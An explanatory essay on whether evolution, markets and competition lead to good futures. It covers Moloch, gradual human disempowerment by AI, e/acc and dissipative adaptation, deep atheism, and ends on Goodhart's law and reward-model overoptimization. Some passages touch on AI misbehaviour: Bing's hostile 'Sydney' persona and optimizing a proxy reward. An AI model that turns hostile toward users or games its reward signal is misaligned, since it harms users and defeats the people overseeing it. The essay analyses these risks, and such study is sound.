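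Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a new book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects that many people would create something far better than paperclips, and he doubts several of the assumptions, including that the future will belong to a single extreme optimizer. People's values might also converge after enough reflection, but he points out that nobody has shown this. He suggests learning from the human case. If small differences between people's values turn out not to be ruinous, then small differences between human and AI values may be less dangerous than claims about fragility imply.

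How far people's values conflict also depends on whether those values are fussy. Suppose that a thousand groups, each with its own idea of perfect pleasure, divide the galaxies equally and are indifferent to what the others do with theirs. If their views are linear, each group gets a thousandth of the value it could have had by controlling everything. If they hold the bounded view above, each group gets practically all the value it could have had, because a thousandth of 10²² stars is still 10¹⁹ stars.

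## What do evolution, markets and other undirected processes steer towards?

Nobody would need to aim for even a narrow target if a process already under way were taking the world there. Some undirected processes do reliably reach rare states, though wind doesn't build sandcastles. *The ground of optimization*, by the AI researcher Alex Flint (2020), offers a way to recognize them. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states, called the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

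A marble in a bowl passes this test because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, even if someone flicks it on the way down. Billiard balls also come to rest in some pattern, but they fail because nudging one ball while the others are still moving changes that pattern. The bottle cap fails too, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

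Flint's best example is an imagined sealed cube of soil and air, 100 meters along each side, with one tree growing in it. Nearly all possible arrangements of those atoms would be a uniform haze, and only a tiny fraction contain a full-grown tree. Yet the tree grows to full size from a seed or sapling, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. No mind directs this, and the tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest.

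A living body also passes the test for several decades, since its cuts heal and its temperature returns to about 37 °C. A dead body in a sealed room decays just as reliably, even if someone turns it over, but decay fails the test because it has too many possible end states. The atoms of a body can spread through a room in vastly more ways than they can form a body, so decay leads from a small set of states to an enormous one. Flint denies that the universe is an optimizing system as it runs down for the same reason, since almost every possible arrangement of its matter is already close to maximum entropy. Similarly, careless readers will leave a shelf of ten books out of alphabetical order, whatever order it started in. But 3,628,799 of the 3,628,800 possible orders aren't alphabetical, so reaching one of them counts as only about 0.0000004 bits of optimization.

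Whether something counts as an optimizing system depends on which features we track. A dead body's temperature moves from any starting value to that of the room, and returns there if someone warms the body, so the body is an optimizing system if we track only temperature. A marble in a bowl counts as one only because we track its position and ignore the heat it leaves in the bowl.

One reviewer of Flint's essay objected that mathematicians already call such targets *attractors*, and that the definition applies to the bacteria in an epidemic as much as to an intelligent agent. That breadth is a drawback for identifying agents, but not for studying evolution and markets, which aren't agents either. The tree example shows that an undirected process can hit a narrow target. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful if such processes often hit targets that people would choose.

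Flint also asks how easily someone could change a system's target. Someone can make a robot put a vase in a different place by changing a few numbers in its memory, but they would have to reshape the bowl to move the marble's resting point. People can partly redirect both evolution and markets. Farmers, for example, redirect evolution when they choose which animals to breed.

### Natural selection and the prudent predator

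Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring than their neighbors do, so a trait can spread even if every member of the population ends up worse off.

Some biologists overlooked this until the mid-1960s. V. C. Wynne-Edwards and others expected animals to limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their food. They reasoned that a population of foxes that ate all its rabbits would starve, so the surviving populations would be those that limited their breeding.

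Within each population, selection works against restraint. Suppose that 99 of every 100 foxes on an island are restrained and raise two cubs each, the other one raises three, and cubs inherit their parents' habit. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained foxes grows by half in every generation, so the unrestrained foxes are in the majority after 12 generations. The rabbits that restrained foxes leave alone don't help restraint spread, because any fox can eat them.

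Restraint can spread if enough of the benefit goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton gave the condition in 1964:

*r* × *B* > *C*

*C* is the number of offspring an animal loses through the behavior, *B* is the number others gain, and *r* is how closely the animal is related to them (one half for full siblings). If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbors raise three more between them, *r* has to be more than one third for selection to favor the behavior. Full siblings are related closely enough, but foxes that merely share a valley are not.

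*Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (Boots, Childs and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on the larvae of a moth that lives in stored grain. The larvae burrow through their food and sometimes eat each other. The experimenters varied the glycerol in the food to make it stiffer for some populations than for others. In the stiffest food, larvae moved less than half as far, so they stayed closer to their siblings. After about ten generations, the experimenters put pairs of larvae from each of the 15 populations into dishes for four hours. Those whose ancestors had lived in stiffer food ate each other less often. The trend was statistically significant, but leaving out any one of the five kinds of food would have made it non-significant. The experimenters had changed only how far the larvae could travel, without breeding them for gentleness, and this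 was enough to change which behavior natural selection favored.

Prudent predators may also exist. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, argue that biologists were wrong to dismiss the idea in the 1970s. In their model, predators live in separate patches of habitat and feed on many kinds of prey. An aggressive predator wipes out its best prey and survives on less suitable kinds. This weakens it, so the next change in the community, such as a disease, can eliminate it from the patch. More moderate predators last longer in each patch and have more time to colonize others, so moderation evolves. Selection must also keep predators from becoming too feeble, because only about a fifth of mutations in the model make a predator more aggressive and the rest make it less so. The model fits several patterns in nature, including the unexplained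 collapse of some invasive species, but other explanations could too.

Wynne-Edwards's critics were too confident that restraint could never evolve, but they were right that an appealing result is no reason to expect it. Where restraint does evolve, predators still eat their prey, and the restraint persists because restrained lineages last longer or spread further.

### Wade's beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade describes selecting entire populations of flour beetles in the laboratory. He kept many small colonies and started new ones every 37 days, breeding from the colonies with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. Colony size responded quickly in both directions. In a control series, where he didn't favor large or small colonies, the average fell from more than 200 adults to about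 50. Wade attributed this to selection among individual beetles, which would mean that the beetles that did best against their neighbors made the whole colony smaller.

Yudkowsky made the experiment famous among his readers as a lesson about wishful thinking. In his account, adults in the lines selected for small colonies "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restraining their breeding. Carlsmith writes in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he checked Wade's paper and couldn't find this result. In Wade's table, adults from the lines bred for small colonies ate fewer eggs and larvae on average than adults from the control lines, and the table doesn't list female larvae separately.

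Wade explained that the small colonies had become small in different ways, which the averages don't show. Some did have more cannibalism than the controls, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Later research on the same beetles supports part of Yudkowsky's account. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) cites two papers by Wade and a colleague that trace the evolution of colony size to cannibalism, but in those papers the larvae eat the eggs.

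Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection for small colonies can produce cannibals, but wrong to present this as the only outcome. Some colonies had lower fertility, which is close to the restraint he said did not appear. Wade's experiment supports the narrower lesson that selection for small colonies favors any inherited change that makes them smaller, whether or not people would find it acceptable.

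Such selection also doesn't always work. Baer and colleagues tested it on a small fish from the southeastern United States, keeping the fullest two of every four tanks in some lines and the emptiest two in others. After six rounds, the two kinds of line did not differ consistently. Baer and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection may work only with very small populations or little mixing between them. In their experiment, each round began with about 44 fish per tank and mixed the survivors from different tanks.

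### What the first welfare theorem promises

What people want has no part in natural selection among foxes, but it does affect a market, because people buy what they want. Economists have a precise result about how far this goes. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if there is no way to make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. The *first welfare theorem* states that every equilibrium of a competitive market economy is Pareto optimal if certain conditions hold:

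- There is a market for everything that matters to anyone, so nobody helps or harms others without a price. Economists call such unpriced effects *externalities*.
- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is big enough to change prices.
- Everyone knows the prices and what they are buying.
- Everyone could always be made slightly happier by a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose some other possible outcome made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not have afforded their new goods at market prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. Together, the new goods would then be worth more than what the economy now produces. But firms that maximize profit already make the most valuable output they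 can at those prices, so the other outcome is impossible.

An externality breaks this. Suppose ten customers in a town each want one vat of dye. The keenest would pay $100 for it, the next $90, and so on down to $10. A vat costs $45 to make, and competition keeps the price at that level, so six people buy one. Together they gain $180, the difference between what the dye was worth to them and what they paid. But each vat also kills $30 worth of fish downstream, so the fishers lose $180 and the trade produces no net benefit.

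Three vats would have been better. The last three customers gain only $45 in total, while their dye costs the fishers $90. If the fishers paid those customers $30, $20 and $10 to go without, all three would be $5 better off and the fishers would save $30. The market outcome therefore wasn't Pareto optimal. A few fishers might arrange such a deal themselves, but thousands along a river rarely manage it. A tax of $30 a vat also works, because it raises the price to $75 and only three customers still buy. The dyers and their customers still pursue their own interests, but the tax changes where the market settles.

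Even a market that meets every condition weighs people's wants by how much they can pay. Suppose a rich man offers $20 for a shop's last bag of rice to feed his dog, and a poor woman offers the $2 she has to feed her child. The man gets the rice, and this is Pareto optimal because giving it to the woman instead would make him worse off. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can also be Pareto optimal. The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) describe Pareto optimality as a minimal standard, which rules out only waste.

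Under the second welfare theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto optimal outcome if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. The theorem requires further assumptions about tastes and technology, and the transfers must not depend on anything people can change, such as how much they work. Somebody must also choose which outcome to aim for, since the market itself doesn't.

The theorems describe an economy already at equilibrium and don't show that an economy will get there. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods in which prices rise whenever demand exceeds supply and fall whenever supply exceeds demand, but never settle and instead circle the equilibrium forever. In Flint's terms, a market can have a well-defined target without a basin of attraction around it. Real markets often do recover well from shocks, as when a bakery burns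 down and others soon bake more bread.

Bakers who work only for the money can therefore serve their customers well, as long as those customers can pay and the trade doesn't harm anyone else. Animals can't pay, so their suffering affects a market only to the extent that buyers care about it.

### Two centuries of improvement

The past two centuries provide some evidence of what growth, competition and deliberate effort have together produced. Around 1800, more than 40 percent of children died before age five. By United Nations estimates, the figure was about 9 percent in 1990 and 3.7 percent in 2023. Life expectancy at birth was about 32 years worldwide in 1900 and 73 in 2024. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for differences in prices. It estimates that about 43 percent of the world was that poor in 1990 and about 10 percent in 2025, which is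 still some 800 million people.

This record would be surprising if undirected processes tended to make things worse for people. But the figures cover only humans. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, and most of those live crowded into industrial sheds.

The chickens show what happens when people redirect selection to serve a market. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared an old breed and a modern one raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 breed averaged 0.9 kg and the 2005 breed 4.2 kg. Such fast growth makes meat cheap but gives many birds painful legs and failing hearts. Buyers got more of what they paid for, while the harm to the birds was an externality. Whether that harm outweighs the benefits to people depends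 heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts.

### How much of the gain did anyone aim at?

Even the gains to humans are a reason to trust undirected processes only to the extent that those processes produced them. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston tried to separate the effect of income on life expectancy from the effects of other causes. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for different decades. In each decade, people in richer countries lived longer, but the entire curve also moved up over time. A country with a given income in the 1960s had a higher life expectancy than one with the same income in the 1930s. If countries had only moved along the old curve as they got richer, life expectancy would have risen just 10 to 25 percent as much as it did. Preston attributed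 the rest to other causes, such as vaccines, better knowledge of hygiene and campaigns against malaria.

That remainder includes the effects of habits that spread from neighbor to neighbor and of drugs that companies developed for profit, so it doesn't measure deliberate effort alone. Growth in rich countries paid for much of the research that later saved lives in poor ones, but Preston's method doesn't count this as an effect of growth.

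Countries might also be rich because their people are healthy, so Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, in *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), looked at changes in income that probably had little to do with health, such as those caused by swings in export prices. They found that 10 percent more income lowers infant mortality by about 2 to 4 percent. Doubling a country's income would then lower it by 13 to 24 percent. Average world income roughly doubled between 1990 and 2023, while infant mortality fell by more than half. This comparison is rough, because the average hides much faster growth in some poor countries, especially China, but it is consistent with Preston's view that income can't explain most of the improvement.

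Vaccination is a clear case of people aiming at the result. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock et al., 2024) uses models of 14 diseases to compare the past 50 years with the same period without vaccination programs. It estimates that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths and account for 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality worldwide. Smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, disappeared because health workers set out to eradicate it and traced the last outbreaks one by one.

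The share due to sanitation is harder to establish. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller compared American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years. They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in these cities' overall mortality in the early twentieth century, and with three quarters of the fall among infants. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), Anderson, Charles and Rees corrected errors in the data and studied more cities. They concluded that none of the measures they examined, including clean water, sewage treatment and rules about milk, had contributed substantially to either fall. Death rates were already falling in many cities before the new waterworks opened, so the answer depends on how death rates would have changed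 without the waterworks.

Growth probably did far more to reduce extreme poverty. David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay, in *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (2016), found that in 121 countries the incomes of the poorest 40 percent rose on average at the same rate as everyone else's. Differences in overall growth explained most of the variation in how the poor fared.

Some people did aim at the growth. By the World Bank's count, China accounts for nearly three quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty since about 1980, and its leaders set out to make the country richer. But they did so largely by letting farmers and traders decide more for themselves. In 1978, before this was allowed, families in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their collective's land so that each could keep what it grew beyond a quota. Harvests rose sharply, and the government later spread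 similar arrangements across the country.

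## Would competition and technological growth lead to a good future on their own?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that technology can change which traits win a competition, and that the new winners might be beings whose lives nobody would want. He therefore rejects the expectation that growth and competition will keep benefiting people as greatly as they have for two centuries. He calls this expectation Panglossian, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that all is for the best.

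Bostrom gives two examples, both set in a future where minds run on computers. In one, people hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better. Those who hand over the most earn the most, until the economy is a network of efficient modules with nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds stay conscious but drop everything that doesn't raise their output. People today put effort into jokes, music and parties partly to show others how clever or healthy they are. If a simple test could prove the same thing, those who skipped the parties would have an advantage, and life might become nothing but repetitive work. He presents both only as possibilities.

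### How competition removes a value

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes the general mechanism with an imaginary island of rats. The first rats have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. They breed until ten thousand rats fill the island and food runs short. Some rats then give up art to look for food, and fewer of their young starve. Eventually no rat makes art, and they are all as hungry as before because they now compete with other full-time foragers.

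The same steps apply to firms or countries:

1. Competitors spend part of their resources on something they value.
2. One of them stops, and uses the savings to get ahead.
3. The others copy it, or shrink and disappear.
4. Once everyone has stopped, nobody has an advantage any more, and the value is gone.

Alexander calls the force behind such traps Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He doesn't think anyone intends the result, and every competitor may hate it.

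The mechanism works only if the value puts its owner at a competitive disadvantage, and many values don't. In another of Alexander's examples, an Ethiopian coffee plantation is desperate to undercut its rivals, but it can't make the coffee much worse because American customers would stop buying it, and it can't cut wages too far because the workers would leave. This protection is easy to lose. The plantation may find a pesticide that raises the harvest but makes customers ill without their knowing why. A baby boom may leave five workers competing for each job. Someone may invent a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than any person. And if the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird, the workers and customers may not care enough to stop it.

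Competitors must also pass on the habit that makes them win. Alexander discusses a Christian movement whose members have as many children as they can. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they also say that about 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement lost children at that rate, each couple would supply only 1.6 new members, and the movement would shrink.

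Even a habit that is passed on reliably may take a long time to become dominant. Suppose that 1 percent of an industry belongs to firms that have stopped spending money on pleasant workplaces, and that these firms grow by 5 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent. They would need about 240 years to own half of the industry, and few industries keep the same products, laws and rivals for that long. The change would be much faster if profits were so thin that firms with pleasant workplaces went bankrupt, which is why Alexander counts surplus resources as a protection. He calls the present age of plenty the "dream time", a term he takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

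A competitor can sometimes postpone acting on a value instead of giving it up. Suppose two groups are racing to settle empty land, and one of them wants to build theaters. If it builds them at once, it falls behind. But it could put everything into settling, as its rival does, and build theaters when the land runs out. This would only delay the theaters, provided that the group's members still wanted them by then and the rival left the group alone.

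Finally, the mechanism works only if competitors can't make and enforce an agreement. Laws against pollution enforce such agreements, and so does students' contempt for classmates who cheat. Agreeing about what would be better isn't enough. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen could hate the rule and still obey it, because nobody can safely be the first to stop.

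Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behavior, and that people who are only 95 percent selfish could do much better. Slight generosity can matter a lot when the advantage from cheating is small. For example, a bakery that saves 2 percent by mistreating its staff loses out if its customers will pay 3 percent more to shop elsewhere. But the same customers would make little difference against a rival with a tenfold advantage.

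The pessimistic argument therefore depends on technology weakening the protections, which Alexander expects to happen. Software can copy itself in minutes, so a population of digital minds could use up any surplus almost immediately, and each copy would inherit the original's habits exactly. Machines could also make workers unnecessary. Alexander grants that technology helps people coordinate but doubts this will be enough, since a country that protects its values at home still has to compete with countries that don't.

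### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. People can easily overlook how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

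In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Most people can buy what they want because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually do almost all tasks. If wages then collapsed and nobody redistributed the profits, most people would be like the woman with $2 for rice, whose need hardly affects what a market provides.

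Governments might change in a similar way. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines to do its work, would lose those reasons. Cultures have had a safeguard too, since an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep such an idea going, it could do more damage. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, later models learned from that writing, and even models from other companies could easily imitate it.

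Humans could gradually lose control through competition between companies, even if no AI system seeks power. Each company replaces workers with AI because its rivals do, and those that profit can spend some of the money lobbying against limits. People might grow richer but lose their influence over what the economy is for. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

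*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, compares this future to *rentier states*, whose governments are funded by sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. These states only partly support the argument. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, but its government spends heavily on public services and jobs for citizens. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil in 1969. But both countries still need human soldiers, clerks and doctors, so neither shows what would happen if a state needed almost no human workers.

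The process may also begin before machines can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while humans still seem to be doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong. Chip factories and power grids depend on stable societies, and voters who see their incomes falling might stop the process while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues show that dependence on people is one important support for human welfare, but not that laws, property rights and habit would fail without it.

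### The case for acceleration

Effective accelerationists, who often shorten the name of their movement to e/acc, expect the same forces to produce something good. Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, sets out the founding argument. (The name is a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.)

Beff Jezos's argument starts from *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and turn it into heat. Jezos concludes that the future is much more likely to be one in which matter captures more *free energy*, the kind of energy that can do work. Living things capture it and multiply, and intelligence helps them find new sources within a lifetime, whereas natural selection takes generations. He sees firms and states as larger "organisms" that compete for resources,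 and says markets move resources to the ones that are useful to civilization. He therefore considers capitalism a form of intelligence too, and thinks people should speed up this whole process.

The argument also draws, more persuasively, on a result from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* connects the speed of adaptation to how much competitors differ. Suppose half of a population leaves three offspring each, the other half leaves one, and offspring take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three quarters of the population belong to the more fertile kind, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring, it would have stayed at two.

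Beff Jezos argues that a civilization should stay varied and let people experiment, because a society that settles on one way of doing things will eventually fall behind those that adapt. This argument is serious because nobody can tell in advance which inventions will prove useful, and a single authority that guesses wrong can hold everyone back.

But Fisher's theorem applies to whatever leaves more copies of itself, good or bad, so variety can speed up the loss of a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage, just as it speeds up the spread of a useful invention. When unrestrained foxes spread across an island, for example, the average number of cubs rises too, until the rabbits run out. The theorem covers only the direct effect of selection, so it leaves out changes in the surroundings such as the loss of the rabbits.

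### What the physics covers

England studied systems that exchange heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while something else does work on them. Examples include a dish of bacteria that a machine shakes in a warm bath, and the Earth in sunlight. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, goes through and accepts England's derivation but disputes the conclusions accelerationists draw from it.

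The derivation builds on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

chance of a process ÷ chance of its exact reverse = e^(entropy released into the surroundings ÷ *k*)

Suppose a billiard ball rolls to a stop and transfers a third of a joule of heat to the table. At room temperature, the chance that the table returns this heat and sends the ball back the way it came is one in a number with more than 30 billion billion digits.

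England used this relation to compare two states, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point. Four things make A more likely than B:

- A is closer to thermal equilibrium.
- The system could return from A to its starting point more easily, as it often can when the route is simple.
- On average, the system turns more of the outside work into heat on the way to A.
- That amount of heat varies less from one route to another.

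The equation adds up four differences as logarithms, but the accelerationists' argument rests on only one of them, the amount of heat. If extra heat contributes 5 in favor of A and a complicated route contributes 8 against it, the total is −3, which makes A about 20 times less likely than B even though A turns more work into heat. So England's result supports the claim that a driven system favors states that dissipate more when other things are equal, which they seldom are.

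Sometimes life doesn't even dissipate more. A tree turns part of the sunlight it catches into sugar and later burns the sugar, so the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would heat the bare soil directly and produce roughly the same total, so the tree has no advantage. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* extends the comparison to planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The difference lies in chemistry and temperature. England's equation does include these, but nobody can calculate their effect for a whole planet, so predicting whether life will arise there still requires studying the chemistry.

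England's conditions don't hold for the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. Even if the universe did tend toward whatever produces the most entropy, that would favor black holes over intelligent life. Burning a kilogram of sugar at room temperature produces about 50,000 joules per kelvin of entropy, while dropping it into a black hole with the mass of the sun would produce about 10²⁴, or nearly 30 billion billion times as much.

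Beff Jezos also writes about turning free energy into "utility", and black holes presumably don't provide any. But what counts as useful depends on a preference ordering, and neither England's equation nor the second law contains one.

### From what is favored to what is good

Even if physics did favor the spread of intelligence, it wouldn't follow that people should help it spread. A reader of the founding notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body should feed new life. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes before they were five, and few people think vaccination was wrong because it interfered with nature.

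The LessWrong essay adds that a trend towards intelligence can't itself be a reason to support that trend. If it were as impossible to resist as gravity is for someone falling out of an airplane, it wouldn't need a movement to support it. If people can resist it, they need some other reason not to.

Accelerationists can say that they value intelligence and want more of it, whether or not it is human. Beff Jezos takes roughly this position and considers it parochial to insist on the human form. This is a preference, and someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to live well will rank the same futures differently. Physics can't settle the disagreement.

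Even those who share this ordering need growth to produce the right kind of minds. Beff Jezos says nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are highly capable but not conscious, because they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. Bostrom describes the opposite case, in which modules win because they lack consciousness. The founding notes propose that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale. If so, competition can't remove it from very capable minds. If consciousness is instead a separate feature that uses resources, its survival depends on what it contributes. Nobody knows which is right, so the evidence doesn't support a confident forecast either way.

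### Deep atheism

The disagreement is partly about how much to trust a process that nobody controls. Carlsmith uses the term *deep atheism* for a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence on its own. Like ordinary atheists, deep atheists believe that no good mind made the world, but they also don't expect nature, tradition or any other substitute for a divine parent to look after people. His main example is Yudkowsky, who wrote about the death of his 19-year-old brother. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe the universe was evil, only that nobody was there to prevent such things.

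Yudkowsky expects intelligence to be extremely good at shaping the world to fit its aims, but he doesn't expect it to choose good aims, as his example of the paperclip machine shows. In his view, reasoning helps a mind work out what its aims require, but the aims themselves have to come from somewhere else.

Some philosophers disagree. They think moral truths exist independently of anyone's wishes and that reason can detect them. If so, intelligent aliens and machines might come to agree with us about morality as they would about arithmetic, and faith in smarter successors would be more reasonable. Carlsmith points out that a weaker version of this theory is less reassuring, because it allows that a mind might recognize the moral truth and not care, much as people can believe they should give money to charity and still keep it.

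He also distinguishes refusing to trust a process blindly from having evidence that it is untrustworthy, two things that deep atheists tend to confuse. Anyone who wants true beliefs should refuse to believe that a process is safe merely because the alternative would be dreadful. Someone who has never looked at a bridge shouldn't assume that it will hold, but their ignorance isn't evidence that it has cracks.

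Starting assumptions don't settle the question either, because they depend on what one wants. Few arrangements of sand are castles, but Carlsmith points out that almost any arrangement will satisfy someone whose only wish is that nothing suffers. Evidence can also quickly overturn a starting assumption. Hardly any arrangement of atoms is a car, but seeing one parked outside is enough to convince a driver that it's there.

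Checking everything takes time and effort, so the mere possibility of danger can't justify constant vigilance. When a parent says that something is safe, a child gains by checking only if the child is likely to judge better than the parent. By this standard, people have good reason to trust a market to supply bread, because markets have done it for centuries. An economy of digital minds has no such record, so it would be a mistake to trust one blindly, but the lack of a record doesn't prove that it would end in disaster.

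### Optimistic cosmism

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, offers an alternative that he calls *optimistic cosmism*. He agrees that the laws of physics show no sign of concern for people, but points out that they allow very small physical systems, such as human beings, to understand their surroundings and make them friendlier. One can imagine a universe where this would be impossible, either because it was too chaotic for anyone inside it to predict or because nothing stable in it could copy itself and evolve.

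In our universe, simple theories explain a lot, and living things can repair themselves and have evolved immune systems. People have built courts and cities, and billions of them can now expect to eat well, learn to read and live past 70. Nielsen finds all this astonishing and thinks people don't notice how astonishing it is because they are used to it.

His optimism is quite different from the accelerationists'. He thinks the universe makes friendly places possible but doesn't think it favors them, so somebody still has to build and maintain them. On that point he is close to Yudkowsky, who accepts that people can improve the world but doubts they will succeed if technology becomes powerful enough. Optimistic cosmism is a reason to try, but not an estimate of how likely people are to succeed.

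Nielsen admits that the evidence has a built-in bias. People could only exist in a universe that allows thinking beings, so the fact that ours does is weaker evidence than it seems. He also finds it hard to define "friendly" apart from human concerns. For example, people are horrified when a wasp larva eats a caterpillar alive, but it is good for the wasp.

Nielsen sees Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as the most serious threat to his own view. In Nielsen's rough version, many civilizations will sooner or later discover a technology that destroys them. The same knowledge that lets people build safe cities would then ensure that those cities don't last. Nielsen writes that the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his habitual optimism.

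### What could settle it?

Some parts of the dispute can be tested by observation. If labor's share of income fell from 60 percent to 20 and schools, pensions and elections carried on as before, institutions would depend on workers less than Kulveit and colleagues believe. Their argument would gain support if public services and political rights declined first where governments relied least on their citizens' work. A falling labor share alone wouldn't decide the question, because people could still live well on dividends or public payments if they kept enough power to protect that income.

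The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is relevant to Alexander's argument because it shows that competitors can sometimes protect a shared value across the whole world. Under the protocol, nearly every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though a country that kept using them might have saved money. This was an easier case than most, since only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available. Similar success with a technology that gave its users a large military or economic advantage would be much stronger evidence that competitors can coordinate.

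The idea that intelligence alone leads to good outcomes would be more credible if very different minds independently reached the same moral conclusions and acted on them. Today's AI systems aren't a clean test of this, because they learn from human writing and would probably repeat human morality even if reasoning alone didn't lead to it.

If astronomers found life on other planets wherever chemistry allowed it, life would look like a common result of flowing energy, but this wouldn't show that intelligence usually follows or that it turns out well. So far they have found no sign of other civilizations. Nielsen quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in 1978 that people might infer from this absence either that we are among the first technical civilizations or that such civilizations all destroy themselves. The second explanation would be strong evidence against optimism about technological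 growth, but the absence fits both explanations equally well.

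## What happens when strong optimization aims at almost the right thing?

Anyone who doesn't trust competition to produce a good future can try to aim for one instead. But what people want is usually hard to measure, so they aim at a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. A school board that wants children to learn compares test scores, and a website owner who wants satisfied readers counts clicks. Optimizing a proxy often improves the real goal too, but past some point, more optimization can stop helping or even do harm.

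This is *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it to control things. People now usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several forms of the law. In the *regressional* form, choosing the options with the highest scores also favors options whose scores overstate how good they are. For example, a basketball team that drafts players by height alone will do better than one that drafts at random, but it won't get the best players (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). In the *extremal* form, selection reaches options so unusual that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Drafting by height alone would favor Robert Wadlow, the tallest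 man on record, who was 2.72 meters tall and needed leg braces to walk.

### The best of 1,024 options

The regressional form is easy to calculate. Suppose a foundation receives 1,024 proposals and can fund only one, so picking the best takes 10 bits of selection. The proposals' true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers score each proposal at its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

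If the reviewers could see the true values, they would pick the best proposal, which would be worth about 3.2 on average. The scores also include errors, which raise their standard deviation to √2, so the top score averages about 4.6. On average, half of that score is true value and half is lucky error, so the winner is worth about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. The share of a high score that reflects true value is:

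variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

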